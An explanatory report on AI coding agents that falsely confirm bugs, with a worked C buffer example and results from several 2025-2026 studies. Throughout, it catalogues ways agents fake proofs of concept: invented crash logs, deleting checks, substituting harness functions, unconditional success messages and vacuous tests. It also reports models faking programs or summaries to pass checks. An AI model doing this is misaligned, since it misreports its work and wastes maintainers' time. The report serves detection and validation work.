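# False bug confirmations by AI agents and how independent re-execution catches them

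## What it takes to confirm a bug, and why an agent may fake it

A software bug is a fault that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. Some bugs only annoy users, but others are vulnerabilities, which let an attacker read private data, run their own code or take a service offline. Developers have long looked for bugs by reading code and by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it. More recently, they have used AI agents for some of this work. An agent here is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools such as code search and a command line, using the result of each tool call in its next step.

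An agent that reads source code can produce bug reports very quickly, but most of them are noise. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple bug-reporting agent on twelve large programs, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite, and collected roughly 2,700 reports. Filtering and triage left 121 genuine new bugs. Until someone tests it by running code, a report is only a *candidate report*, a claim that a program has a particular bug. The usual way to sort candidates is to ask for a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input, script or test that should trigger the bug when run. Some papers use "proof of vulnerability" for much the same thing.

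An agent can produce something that looks like a PoC but proves nothing. A *false confirmation* is a bug that an agent reports as proven when the evidence does not show it in the unmodified program. Zhao and colleagues hold that "a bad PoC is worse than no output", which seems right because a report without a PoC at least leaves the reader suspicious.

### A false report to keep in mind

Here is a small piece of C, which will serve as the example throughout.

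```c
static void copy_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);      /* copies len bytes into buf */
    /* ... uses the first len bytes of buf ... */
}

int read_packet(const char *data, size_t len) {
    if (len > 64) return -1;    /* too long: reject */
    copy_name(data, len);       /* the only call to copy_name */
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose an agent receives a candidate report that `copy_name` copies `len` bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking `len`, so a long packet causes a buffer overflow. (A buffer overflow is a write past the end of a block of memory, which can corrupt whatever lies next to it.) `copy_name` does lack a check, but its only caller rejects any `len` above 64, so no packet can cause the overflow. The report is false, and an agent asked to write a PoC for it should answer that none exists.

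Mistakes like this happen in practice. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) ran AI auditors on the firmware of Caliptra, a component that secures the start-up of data-centre chips, and had Caliptra's maintainers label the findings. When the model was given one file at a time and no tools, a quarter of the sampled findings were false, partly because the model missed checks in callers.

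The check that prevents a suspected bug can even be in the same function. In October 2025, a user filed a report against curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report vulnerabilities. *Buffer Overflow in WebSocket Handshake (lib/ws.c:1287)* (aybanda, 2025) claimed that curl overflows a buffer through `strcpy`, a C function that does not check length. But in the code quoted in the report, the buffer holds 40 bytes, and just above the copy curl returns an error if the key would not fit.

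### The chain from claim to confirmation

The *target* is the specific version of the program that is reported to contain the bug. The *harness* is the code that runs the target on a given input. The *signal* is whatever someone observes when the PoC runs, such as a crash, a printed line, or a changed file. Often the signal comes from a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that stops a program and writes a report when the program misuses memory or triggers undefined behavior. The *oracle* is the rule or program that decides whether a signal counts as the bug.

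In the example, the target is the program that contains both functions. The harness might be a short script that connects to it and sends a packet. If the developers build the target with a memory sanitizer, the first byte written past the end of `buf` stops the program, and the sanitizer's report is the signal. A reasonable oracle would accept only a report that `copy_name` wrote past the end of `buf`.

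A bug claim is confirmed when a proof of concept (PoC) exists, it runs, it produces a signal, the signal comes from the unmodified target, and the reported bug caused the signal. A false confirmation fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

The requirement that a PoC run is stricter than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues rejected PoCs that stopped on an unrelated error, as well as standalone programs that imitated the target without running the suspect code. But a valid PoC doesn't have to cause a crash. One bug in their collection made Firefox's JavaScript engine fall back to a slow path without any error or wrong result. The PoC timed two nearly identical loops, and the one that hit the bug took 165 milliseconds, while the other took 5.

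The last link is probably the easiest to overlook, because everything before it can be correct. The curl report above ended with instructions to start a server, connect to it with curl and "observe successful exploitation". The output it included, `HTTP/1.1 101 Switching Protocols`, is a server's normal reply when it accepts a WebSocket connection, so it indicates that curl was working.

In a subtler version, the harness calls `read_packet` with `len` set to 64 but passes an array of only 10 bytes. The length check allows the call because `buf` holds 64 bytes. `memcpy` then reads past the end of the harness's array, and the sanitizer stops the program at the exact line named in the report. But the sanitizer has detected an illegal read caused by a bug in the harness, not the illegal write to `buf` that the report claimed.

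The *validator* is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects a PoC, and it is separate from the agent that wrote the PoC. In *independent re-execution*, the validator runs the PoC itself in a fresh copy of the target and ignores the agent's account of its own run.

Zhao and colleagues write the whole job, producing the PoC and judging it, as one function of the target $S$ and the candidate report $r$:

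$$
\mathcal{V}(S, r) =
\begin{cases}
p_r & \text{if } r \text{ is valid and a PoC is possible,} \\
\bot & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_r$ is a valid PoC and $\bot$ means "none". They assume that a valid PoC implies a true report, and they explicitly do not assume the reverse. So $\bot$ can mean either that the report is false or that the bug is real but nobody could build a PoC for it. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives the same caution about its oracles, since a rejection shows only that one specific proof failed. For the 64-byte buffer, $\bot$ is correct because the report is false. We know that from reading `read_packet`, and a hundred failed attempts at an overflow would not establish it.

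### What a PoC may touch

The rest of this report relies on a standard of evidence stated by MacDonald and colleagues. A PoC counts only if it triggers the reported flaw by feeding attacker-controlled inputs to unmodified production code. It may construct any input and run the program through the entry points that an attacker can reach. It may also reuse the project's existing mocks (stand-ins for components that are absent during a test) for hardware outside the target. It may not change the production code or replace the code under test, because an attacker can do neither.

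In the example, a PoC may send `read_packet` a packet of any length and content. It must not delete the length check, or paste `copy_name` into its own program and overflow the buffer there.

A PoC that calls `copy_name` directly with a `len` of 100 fails the standard, even though it leaves the target's code untouched and produces a real sanitizer report of the right kind of write in the right function. No attacker can reach `copy_name` without going through the check, and MacDonald and colleagues instruct their reviewing agent to reject PoCs that bypass a sanitizing entry point in this way. A future second caller might forget the check, and that fragility may well be worth telling the maintainers about, but it is a different claim from the one in the report, and the crash does not make the report's claim true.

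What the attacker controls depends on the target. For Caliptra, it includes mailbox commands and firmware images. In the server software that Shakevsky and colleagues study, the attacker more often controls network requests and serialized objects that cross a trust boundary. For bugs unrelated to security, Zhao and colleagues ask whether an ordinary user, rather than an attacker, could trigger the bug through normal operation.

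Confirming a bug, in the sense used here, requires showing that an attacker's input reaches the fault, but not that the attacker gains anything. An out-of-bounds read of a single byte can be a real bug and still be useless on its own. Shakevsky and colleagues distinguish a proof of vulnerability, which shows a broken security property in isolation, from a *proof of exploitability*, which shows an attacker getting a concrete capability, such as running code or reading a file, on a deployed system. Confirmation falls between the two.

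When a PoC doesn't meet the standard, MacDonald and colleagues treat the finding as unverified rather than refuted. They close it only if the attempt reveals a guard that blocks the attack, such as the length check in `read_packet`.

### Fabricated, tampered, or just mistaken

A *fabricated confirmation* is a false confirmation whose claimed run or output never occurred. In the example, the agent never gets a crash, so it writes a fake sanitizer report with plausible memory addresses and submits it.

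curl's maintainers received a real one in May 2025. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, retells it from a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer. The report described a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of the HTTP/3 protocol, and it came with a PoC, set-up instructions and output from the debugger GDB. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Stenberg said that he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

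A *tampered confirmation* comes from a real run that the agent made after changing the target, the harness or a check. For example, the agent deletes `if (len > 64) return -1;`, rebuilds the program, sends 100 bytes and gets a sanitizer report. Tampering is harder to see in a log than fabrication because the output is authentic. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents with tools, uses a similar notion of tampering for tasks in general: the agent modifies code or state that matters to the evaluation, which changes what is being measured.

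Both differ from an honest misreading of the code. Someone who looks at `copy_name`, misses the check in its caller and reports an overflow has made a false claim but has not fabricated evidence. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a tidy report of a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code, which he received on 28 December 2023 with a proposed fix attached. He read the code three times, could not find the overflow, questioned the reporter repeatedly and closed the issue that afternoon. A comment printed by The Stack, a technology news site, suggests that such reports can come about when someone spots `strcpy`, which many tutorials present as unsafe, and has a language model write the report without understanding the checks around the call.

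False confirmations can also occur without fabrication or tampering. The harness with the 10-byte array might contain a programming error made by an agent that believed the report. If the agent presents the result as proof, it is still a false confirmation, because the signal doesn't come from the reported bug.

All of these definitions concern the evidence, not the agent's intent. An agent that deletes the length check may be cheating, or it may have disabled the check while debugging and lost track of it fifty steps later. Nobody can reliably tell which from outside, but it is much easier to establish what ran and on which code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* likewise assigns its categories from command logs, file reads and writes, and changes to protected files. Intent may matter a great deal to someone who studies why models behave like this, but the tampered PoC is worthless either way to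 someone who has to decide whether to send a bug report to a maintainer.

### Why "produce a working PoC" invites it

Faking a bug confirmation is a case of specification gaming, which many papers call "reward hacking". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the paper's example, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over to raise that face instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

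"Produce a working PoC" is a specification of this kind, and it is weakest when the agent reports its own success. The person who sets the task wants to know whether the bug is real, but measures whether the agent returns a PoC and says that it works. The two mostly coincide when the report is true, although an honest PoC can take hours of building and debugging and a convincing write-up takes one paragraph. If the report is false, no honest work can satisfy the instruction, while an invented log or a deleted check can satisfy it immediately. The honest answer, that there is no working PoC, looks like failure. Zhao and colleagues describe agents as biased toward "success", and in their tests two ordinary coding agents failed to reject 96% and 85% of the false reports they received.

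The same thing happens outside bug hunting. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a batch of small tasks, including one to summarise an article whose file was empty. The prompt described a loose check that would look for an answer to every task in the right format. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, found the empty file, read the scoring code, saw that it tested only the format, and made up a summary. As with the false report about `copy_name`, there was nothing to find, but the measure rewarded finding it. Across the paper's tasks, giving models an explicit way to opt out substantially reduced this sort of behaviour but did not eliminate it, so a pipeline should at least let the agent answer "no PoC exists" without counting that as a failure.

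Having something other than the agent produce the verdict helps only if the agent cannot access whatever produces it. *SysAdmin*, a 2026 study of agents doing system administration, describes a case in which GPT-5 Mini had to compile the database SQLite and could not. It read the test file to learn the acceptance criteria, then wrote a fake `sqlite3` program that mimicked the expected outputs, along with dummy files for the coverage checks. A test that checks only those outputs cannot distinguish the fake from the real database.

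## Recognising the forms of false confirmation

Someone who judges a PoC can usually look at the files the agent submitted, the output of a run, and the target's source code at the reported version. Nearly every false confirmation leaves a mismatch between two of these, though a hurried reader may well miss it. To illustrate, suppose the two functions from the 64-byte buffer example make up a file called `packet.c`, with the `memcpy` on line 3, the length check on line 8, and the call to `copy_name` on line 9.

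Researchers have described the forms much better than they have counted them. Zhao and colleagues come closest to a count. They judged every PoC in their comparison of agents by hand, and they called a PoC invalid on any of three grounds:

- It was a stand-alone program that only mimicked the target.
- It called internal functions, relied on invalid data or needed an unrealistic set-up, although normal use of a public interface could have triggered the bug.
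- It stopped on an error that had nothing to do with the bug.

But they published only the total number of invalid PoCs, so we can't tell whether imitations or unrelated errors are more common.

### Invented output

An agent that cannot get a crash may write the crash report itself. For the buffer, a shortened version could look like this (AddressSanitizer is a widely used memory sanitizer for C and C++):

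```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 100
    #0 memcpy
    #1 copy_name     packet.c:3
    #2 read_packet   packet.c:9
    #3 main          harness.c:12
```

The numbered lines are a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress when the program stopped, innermost first. The trace describes an impossible event, because a 100-byte packet makes `read_packet` return on line 8, before reaching line 9, although the error type, function names and line numbers for `packet.c` all look right. Reading the eleven lines of source is enough to reject the log here, but in a real project the size check might be five files away, and the same log would look convincing.

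Genuine reports contain a lot of redundant detail that a reader can check. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) prints one that the security company's agents obtained from SQLite during a practice round of the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition for systems that find and patch bugs without human help. The report places a one-byte write at an address ending in `4c878`, "0 bytes after" a 65,656-byte region that starts at an address ending in `3c800`. The two addresses differ by `0x10078`, which is 65,656 in decimal. A map further down has one entry for every eight bytes of the program's memory. The marked row starts at `4c800`, and its sixteenth entry is the first that the program may not touch. The first fifteen entries cover 120 bytes, or `0x78`, so the sixteenth starts at `4c878`. The stack trace leads from the fuzzing harness through SQLite's query engine into its zipfile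 extension, and a second trace shows the same extension allocating the memory.

An invented report may fail one of these tests because a region's size doesn't match its addresses or because it names a function that the target doesn't contain. But passing the tests proves little, since a capable model can calculate a size that matches the addresses or copy a genuine report from somewhere else. The log of the agent's commands provides better evidence of an invented report, because no command in it produced the output that the agent submitted.

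In a milder form of false confirmation, the agent declares success without properly running the finished PoC, but doesn't forge a log. Zhao and colleagues saw their PoC-writing agent stop early in this way, so they added a second prompt telling it to run the PoC again and save the output in a separate evidence folder. This makes an omission easier to notice, but the agent still supplies that evidence itself.

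When a system detects crashes itself, an agent's invented output cannot count as confirmation. In one of Theori's runs, the harness for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, printed about 60 kB of text when the target crashed, which was more than the system would pass to the agent. The agent never saw that it had succeeded, but the backend had already detected the crash, saved the input and stopped the agent.

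### A stand-alone imitation

In an imitation the crash is real, but the agent's own program is what crashes:

```c
/* poc.c */
#include <string.h>

static void copy_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
}

int main(void) {
    char data[100] = {0};
    copy_name(data, sizeof data);
    return 0;
}
```

Building this PoC with AddressSanitizer and running it produces an authentic report of a 100-byte write in a function called `copy_name`. The log of the agent's commands is also genuine, since the agent did compile and run something. The stack trace exposes the false confirmation because it lists `poc.c` where it should list `packet.c`. Deleting the target from the disk is a cruder test that also works, because the PoC still "confirms" the bug.

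The imitation shows that `copy_name` would overflow if called with 100 bytes, which nobody disputed, but it leaves out `read_packet`, the only part of the program that determines whether the report is true. This omission is probably typical, because an agent that shortens code for a demonstration keeps the suspicious lines and drops the surrounding code, where checks tend to be.

Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *FaultLine*, report that agents writing tests for known vulnerabilities often imitate the flaw in separate code instead of triggering it in the project. Their system gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a vulnerability report and a Java, C or C++ project, and asked for a test that demonstrates the flaw. The prompt forbade tests that "simulate" the vulnerability in this way. For the evaluation, they also made every function in the project print its name when called, and they accepted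 a test only if its output included the name of a method that the official fix had changed. An imitation fails this check unless the agent also makes it print such a name.

Partial imitations are harder to judge. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write PoCs for Java vulnerabilities. Its prompt forbids re-implementing complex library classes but allows a minimal local stub if a small helper type is missing, since otherwise the test may not compile. That seems a sensible compromise, but a reviewer who finds a home-made class in a PoC has to work out whether the class matters to the bug.

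### An edited target

Here the agent deletes line 8 of `packet.c`, rebuilds the program and sends it 100 bytes. The submission looks more convincing than an imitation because the harness is ordinary, the packet arrives through the public entry point, and the stack trace includes the right file.

Line numbers can still reveal a careless edit. If the agent deletes line 8, the call to `copy_name` moves up from line 9, so the trace shows `read_packet` at `packet.c:8`. In the original file, that line holds the length check and calls nothing. But if the agent changes `64` to `640` in the check, or comments the line out, every line number stays correct. The 100-byte write still contradicts the original source, as it did in the invented log, but only a reader who knows about the check will notice. Comparing the agent's copy with a clean one finds the edit directly (see the later section on unmodified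 code).

Honest agents edit the target too. Under the *FaultLine* prompt, the agent is "highly encouraged to insert print statements in the existing source files" while it debugs. Print statements are useful because they show how far an input gets, but they also make changed source files normal at the end of an honest run, and one deleted check is easy to overlook among forty harmless print lines. Edits alone are therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and it matters more whether the crash still happens without them.

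MacDonald and colleagues write that an agent might "manufacture" a PoC by weakening a security check, and their pipeline looks for weakened production checks and deleted assertions. They present these as dangers to guard against and don't report how many such PoCs the pipeline caught, so it is unclear how often agents produce them.

An agent can get the same effect without changing the target's files. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) generates tests for reported bugs in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A model writing such a test may "cheat" (the paper's word) by overriding one of the target's functions inside the test with a version that has the vulnerable behaviour described in the report. The test then runs the model's function instead of the original, so it confirms a bug that the model wrote.

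Chen and colleagues list three kinds of cheating that they don't count as confirmation: redefining key functions, bypassing the intended execution path, and adding auxiliary logic that makes the validation succeed for the wrong reason. Redefinition leaves the clearest trace because the test defines a function name that the target already defines. Before each run, their system compares the test with the target's list of functions and removes such duplicates. They concede that subtler changes of meaning may get through. They also note that redefining a function can hide a real bug if the model's version accidentally fixes it.

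### An altered harness, mock or build

The C equivalent of an override is a harness that swaps the function under test for another:

```c
/* harness.c */
#define read_packet original_read_packet
#include "packet.c"
#undef read_packet

int read_packet(const char *data, size_t len) {
    copy_name(data, len);       /* no length check */
    return 0;
}
```

The first line renames the real `read_packet` while the compiler reads `packet.c`, and the harness then supplies its own version without the check. If the rest of the harness sends 100 bytes to `read_packet`, the sanitizer reports an overflow in `copy_name`. `packet.c` itself is unchanged, so comparing the target's files shows no difference. The substitution is again visible in a file name, because the frame for `read_packet` lists `harness.c`.

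Mocks need more judgement because a PoC may mock hardware but not the code under test. For example, it may use a fake network card that delivers a 100-byte packet to `read_packet`, but it may not replace `read_packet` itself.

A mock built in good faith can still produce a false result. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned firmware for Caliptra's control unit, two maintainers reviewed the findings that remained at the end, and both rejected one because the real hardware prevents an access that the mock had allowed. A log or a diff would not reveal this error, since the agent had no need to alter anything, so catching it required people who knew the hardware.

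A check can also disappear during the build. Suppose the developers had written line 8 as `assert(len <= 64);`. C compilers remove assertions when the build defines the macro `NDEBUG`, so an agent that adds `-DNDEBUG` to the build command gets a real overflow from unedited source. Whether this is tampering depends on what the developers ship. If the released program keeps its assertions, the agent has switched off a working check. But many projects define `NDEBUG` for their releases, and then the overflow is a real bug that a debug build would hide. The way to tell is to compare the agent's build command with the one that produces the released program.

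A build setting can also produce a false confirmation. Some debug builds stop the program at an arithmetic overflow that the released version would ignore. MacDonald and colleagues mark findings that depend only on this behaviour as not exploitable. They acknowledge that their automated comparison treats build files as test code, so it could pass a PoC that uses a build flag to disable a production check. They rely on a later review to catch such cases.

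### A success message that appears whatever happens

```c
/* poc.c */
int main(void) {
    char data[100] = {0};
    read_packet(data, sizeof data);
    puts("[VULN] buffer overflow in copy_name confirmed");
    return 0;
}
```

This PoC calls the real, unmodified target through its public entry point. `read_packet` rejects the packet and returns -1, but the PoC ignores the return value and the `[VULN]` message still appears. Any validator that searches the output for `[VULN]` will accept the PoC.

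The message does not confirm the overflow, because the program prints it unconditionally after the call, and a harmless 10-byte packet produces the same line. If the target was built with a memory sanitizer, the message is evidence against the overflow, because the sanitizer would have stopped the program at the first bad write, before `puts` ran.

In larger programs, it is harder to spot the missing condition and the reason the input didn't reach the vulnerable code. Nitin and colleagues describe a test that CodeAct 2.1, a general-purpose coding agent, wrote for a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for schedules, that lets an attacker run Java code hidden in a schedule. The agent's string contained code to write a file under `/tmp`, but it had only two parts separated by spaces, and a valid schedule has six or seven, so the input never reached the vulnerable line. A test that simply prints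 its message after the call would still report success, an error that checking for the file would catch.

Gezgin and colleagues measured something close to this. Their PoCs had to print `[VULN]`, and they instructed the agent to have the marker printed only after the program itself had checked for the expected effect, such as a new file. In 338 runs, 116 PoCs passed the pipeline's own validation, which required the marker and a normal exit. When the researchers traced which code had run, they found that 51 of the 116 (44%) had printed the marker without reaching the known vulnerable location.

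The 51 should not all be read as unconditional messages, because a PoC can run a real check for an effect that has another cause. In some runs, the pipeline also gave the agent a suspected path through the program, which could be wrong, and required the PoC to reach the end of it. The paper's example path, for an SQL injection flaw in the Java platform JeecgBoot, ends at a line that logs "SQL Injection!" inside the project's own injection filter. A PoC that reaches this line seems to have triggered the filter rather than bypassed it.

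### A test that cannot detect the bug

Some tests never run the target at all. For the buffer, an agent could submit this as its PoC:

```sh
if grep -q 'memcpy(buf, src, len)' packet.c; then exit 1; fi
```

One form of false confirmation is a script that searches the source for the suspicious line and exits with an error code only if it finds it. *FaultLine* required tests to exit with an error code when the vulnerability exists and pass when it doesn't. Nitin and colleagues report that agents frequently stopped at a test that met only some of the requirements, such as one that looked for a particular line in the source without building the project or running the vulnerable code. They don't say how many such tests they saw, and the observation dates from 2025, with a model that is now old.

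A test that only inspects the source text merely repeats the candidate report. If the report pointed to an unchecked `memcpy`, the test checks that the `memcpy` is there. If the developers later replace it with a bounded copy, the test starts to pass, just as a real regression test would. Reviewers can recognise such a test because it never runs any function in the target. It also finishes almost instantly and works on a machine without a compiler.

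Other tests, which MacDonald and colleagues call vacuous, do run the target but make an assertion that holds with or without the bug. In a test named `test_copy_name_overflow`, the line `assert(sizeof data > 64);` only checks that 100 is more than 64. A more misleading version is `assert(read_packet(data, 100) == -1);`. It passes because the length check works, but the test runner shows a green tick next to the word "overflow". The researchers' automated check ignores whether a test passed, because a test can pass either by triggering the bug or by asserting that the program behaved well.

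An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a completed run is weak evidence of a bug. Experts repaired 139 vulnerable contracts but left the original bug descriptions unchanged, so every description was now false. The system still produced a test that compiled and ran for 64 of the contracts with DeepSeek-R1 and for 87 with GPT-5-mini. It then compared each contract's state before and after the attack, and this comparison rejected nearly all of the tests. A validator that accepted any test that ran without errors would have confirmed dozens of bugs that no longer existed.

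When a failing test is taken as confirmation of a bug, as in *FaultLine*, an unrelated error can cause a false confirmation. Suppose the harness for `read_packet` tries to load its packet from a file, can't find the file and aborts. The exit code is the one the validator checks for, but the target hasn't processed any data. This is the last of Zhao and colleagues' three grounds, and perhaps the easiest to recognise, because the error message is unrelated to the reported bug. An agent can easily make this mistake innocently by checking the exit code without reading the message.

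### A real crash that proves too little

The standard of evidence rules out the direct call to `copy_name` with 100 bytes because it is weak proof. Unlike in the cases above, though, the agent forged nothing, and the log is a true record of what happened.

The stack trace shows the shortcut because the harness calls `copy_name` directly and `read_packet` is missing. The harness also needs the line `#include "packet.c"`, because the keyword `static` hides `copy_name` from other files. Neither sign alone proves the confirmation false. If `copy_name` were a documented function of a public library, calling it directly would be normal use, and the crash might be valid proof of a bug.

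A contract in the *SmartPoC* benchmark has the same structure as the buffer example. Its function `draw` passes the current time to an internal function, `payOut`, which pays only if that time is more than 24 hours old. This payment can never happen because the time passed is always the current one, yet the benchmark labels the contract as vulnerable to time manipulation. A test contract that inherits from this one could trigger the payment by calling `payOut` directly with a time more than 24 hours old. Chen and colleagues would presumably count that as bypassing the execution path, which they list as a form of cheating.

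"Cheating" seems too strong a word for many such cases. An agent that calls `payOut` or `copy_name` directly may have misunderstood which inputs an attacker controls, and anyone reading the test can see what it does. An invented log is a reason to doubt everything else from the same run, but a direct call is a reason to ask the agent for an input that goes through the public entry point. The bug may also be real, since Zhao and colleagues' criterion about internal functions covers cases where normal use could have triggered it.

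A proof can also fall short by entering through the public interface but stopping before the harm. Nitin and colleagues construct an example from the cron-utils flaw, in which the library copies the user's text into an error message and then evaluates that message as code. A test could send a schedule containing the letters "abcd" and fail if they appear in the message. It would run the vulnerable method and fail exactly when the flaw exists. But the reported flaw is that an attacker can inject code, and the test doesn't inject any. Nitin and colleagues therefore require tests for this class of bug to show that the embedded code executes. For path traversal, in which an attacker escapes from the intended folder, a test has to read or write a file outside the project's directory.

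*FaultLine*'s tests reached a vulnerable function in 31 of 100 projects, but the researchers accepted only 16 after inspecting them by hand.

| Form | On the 64-byte buffer | Telltale trace |
|---|---|---|
| Invented output | A handwritten report of a 100-byte write | No command produced the output; the path in the stack trace contradicts the source |
| Stand-alone imitation | A copy of `copy_name` overflows in `poc.c` | The stack trace contains no target files; the PoC works with the target deleted |
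| Edited target | The agent deletes line 8 or changes `64` to `640` | The source differs from a clean copy; line numbers may not fit the original |
| Altered harness or mock | The harness supplies its own `read_packet` | A function of the target has a second definition, and the stack trace leads to that one |
| Altered build | A flag removes the length check | The build command differs from the one for the released program |
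| Unconditional success message | `[VULN]` appears after `read_packet` returns -1 | The same message appears for a 10-byte packet; the sanitizer reports nothing |
| Source-reading test | `grep` finds the `memcpy` | No function in the target runs |
| Vacuous assertion | The test asserts that 100 is more than 64 | The assertion holds with or without the bug |
| Unrelated error | The harness aborts before it sends a packet | The error message concerns something else |
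| Direct call with impossible arguments (weak, not forged) | The harness passes 100 bytes straight to `copy_name` | `read_packet` is missing from the stack trace |

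## How often agents report bugs they have not shown

The best measurement of how often agents falsely confirm bugs comes from a hand-judged comparison by Zhao and colleagues. They gave two ordinary coding agents a mix of true and false bug reports and asked for a PoC for each.

### Two agents, 192 reports

The 192 reports concerned seven large projects: Chromium, Firefox, OpenSSL, FFmpeg, SQLite, Wasmtime and Redis. Half were true and half were false. A model wrote 96 of them, using the bug-reporting agent from the researchers' own campaign. By 10 February 2026 the agent had produced 1,214 reports on these projects, and the dataset includes all 48 that were true, along with 48 false ones. People wrote the other 96, which came from the projects' bug trackers. Developers had confirmed 48 of these and rejected 48.

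The two agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Each received a report, a command line, and a container with the project's source code and a finished build. Each was instructed to produce a valid PoC or report that none was possible. A valid PoC had to trigger the bug in the real program and show concrete evidence, such as a sanitizer report or a difference between two runs.

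| Reports (48 in each row) | Claude Code: valid / invalid / no PoC | Codex: valid / invalid / no PoC |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by a model | 26 / 22 / 0 | 23 / 23 / 2 |
| True, written by people | 17 / 29 / 2 | 24 / 17 / 7 |
| False, written by a model | 0 / 47 / 1 | 0 / 42 / 6 |
| False, written by people | 0 / 45 / 3 | 0 / 40 / 8 |

Claude Code claimed to have produced a proof of concept (PoC) for 92 of the 96 false reports (96%), and Codex claimed one for 82 (85%). Given the sample size, random variation alone means the underlying rates could be roughly 90% to 98% for Claude Code and 77% to 91% for Codex. On the 96 true reports, Claude Code produced 43 valid PoCs and 51 invalid ones, while Codex produced 47 valid and 40 invalid ones.

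The more worrying result appears when we compare the two halves. Claude Code returned a PoC for 94 true reports and 92 false ones, so the mere fact that it returned one says almost nothing about whether the report was true:

$$
\frac{P(\text{PoC claimed} \mid \text{true report})}{P(\text{PoC claimed} \mid \text{false report})} = \frac{94/96}{92/96} \approx 1.02
$$

Codex's ratio is 87/82, or about 1.06, where a ratio of 1 would mean no information. Codex declined more often, but nine of the 23 reports it declined described real bugs.

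In practice the odds are worse, because most candidate reports are false. Only about 4% of the 1,214 reports were true new bugs. If Claude Code treated all the others like the 48 false ones in the sample, it would return about 1,190 PoCs for the full set, of which 26, or about one in 46, would be valid. The same calculation for Codex also gives about one in 46. This extrapolation is rough, partly because some of the discarded reports were duplicates of real bugs, but it gives an idea of what a maintainer would face if an agent's own claims were the only filter.

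Running the agent a second time yields valid PoCs for some additional reports, but also many more invalid PoCs. Zhao and colleagues' system, which adds separate agents to check each report and re-run each PoC, costs about twice as much per report as Claude Code alone ($5.02 against $2.42). To match the spending, they ran Claude Code a second time on all 192 reports. The second run produced 39 valid PoCs and 141 invalid ones, totals very close to those of the first. Together the two runs found a valid PoC for 56 reports, 13 more than the first run alone, but someone would have had to inspect 366 PoCs to find them.

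Trusting only the reports that get a PoC in both runs would still let through most of the false ones. The first run returned no PoC for 6 reports and the second for 12, with 4 in common, so 178 reports got a PoC both times. At most 96 of those can be true, so Claude Code wrongly confirmed at least 82 of the 96 false reports in both runs.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily prevent false reports if all of them only read and argue. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some explicitly told to find fault, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a decryption flaw, but one test that ran the code showed that it did not.

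### What the 96% includes

Quoting 96% as the rate at which Claude Code fabricates evidence would be a mistake, because a false report has no valid PoC. Anything an agent submits for one is invalid, whether it is an invented log, an imitation of the target or an honest test with a mistake in it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unaided agents "tend to game the task", but the published counts would be the same if the agents had believed the reports and misread their own results.

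The 51 and 40 invalid PoCs for true reports are even harder to interpret. One ground for rejection was a needless call to an internal function, so some of these PoCs may have triggered the real bug in a way the rules disallowed. The developers of the competing system also judged the PoCs. This matters little for the false reports, where no PoC could pass, but for the true reports a strict judge and a lenient one might count noticeably different numbers of invalid PoCs.

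Another concern is that the researchers drew the 48 model-written false reports at random from those their own system had rejected, then confirmed by hand that they were false. The sample therefore leaves out any false report that the system had wrongly accepted. This probably inflates the system's own score more than it distorts the scores of the unaided agents. If anything, false reports that one system can recognise should be easier for other agents to decline, yet the agents accepted nearly all of them. The human-written false reports didn't go through this filter, and the results were almost the same, with 45 and 40 claimed PoCs compared with 47 and 42 for the model-written ones.

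The human-written reports also pose a problem, because developers sometimes reject a report when the behaviour it describes is real but intended. An agent can demonstrate such behaviour truthfully and still be wrong to call it a bug. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the 48 rejections were of this kind. For those that were, a "false confirmation" would be a wrong judgement about what the program should do, not a forged or botched test.

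The agents also had internet access, so they could have copied a published PoC for a known bug. Two of the researchers read all the logs and found no sign of copying. Copying would have raised the number of valid PoCs anyway, so it can't explain the poor results.

### Later models

Both models are out of date. Zhao and colleagues used newer ones, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, for part of their bug-finding campaign, but not for this comparison. Nobody seems to have repeated the 192-report test on later models, so we don't know whether those models decline false reports more often.

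The closest later measurement covers a different kind of bug, cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script that runs in another user's browser. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for XSS bugs in web applications with access to their source code. In one experiment, where the validator checked only that a script had run in a browser, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real.

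The XSS agent was wrong in 91% of its claims, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 96%. The 96% is the share of false reports for which Claude Code claimed a PoC, while the 91% is a share of the claims the XSS agent made about candidates it chose itself. The figures from the 192 reports that correspond to the 91% are 77% for Claude Code (143 invalid PoCs out of 186) and 72% for Codex (122 out of 169), and both depend on half of the reports being true.

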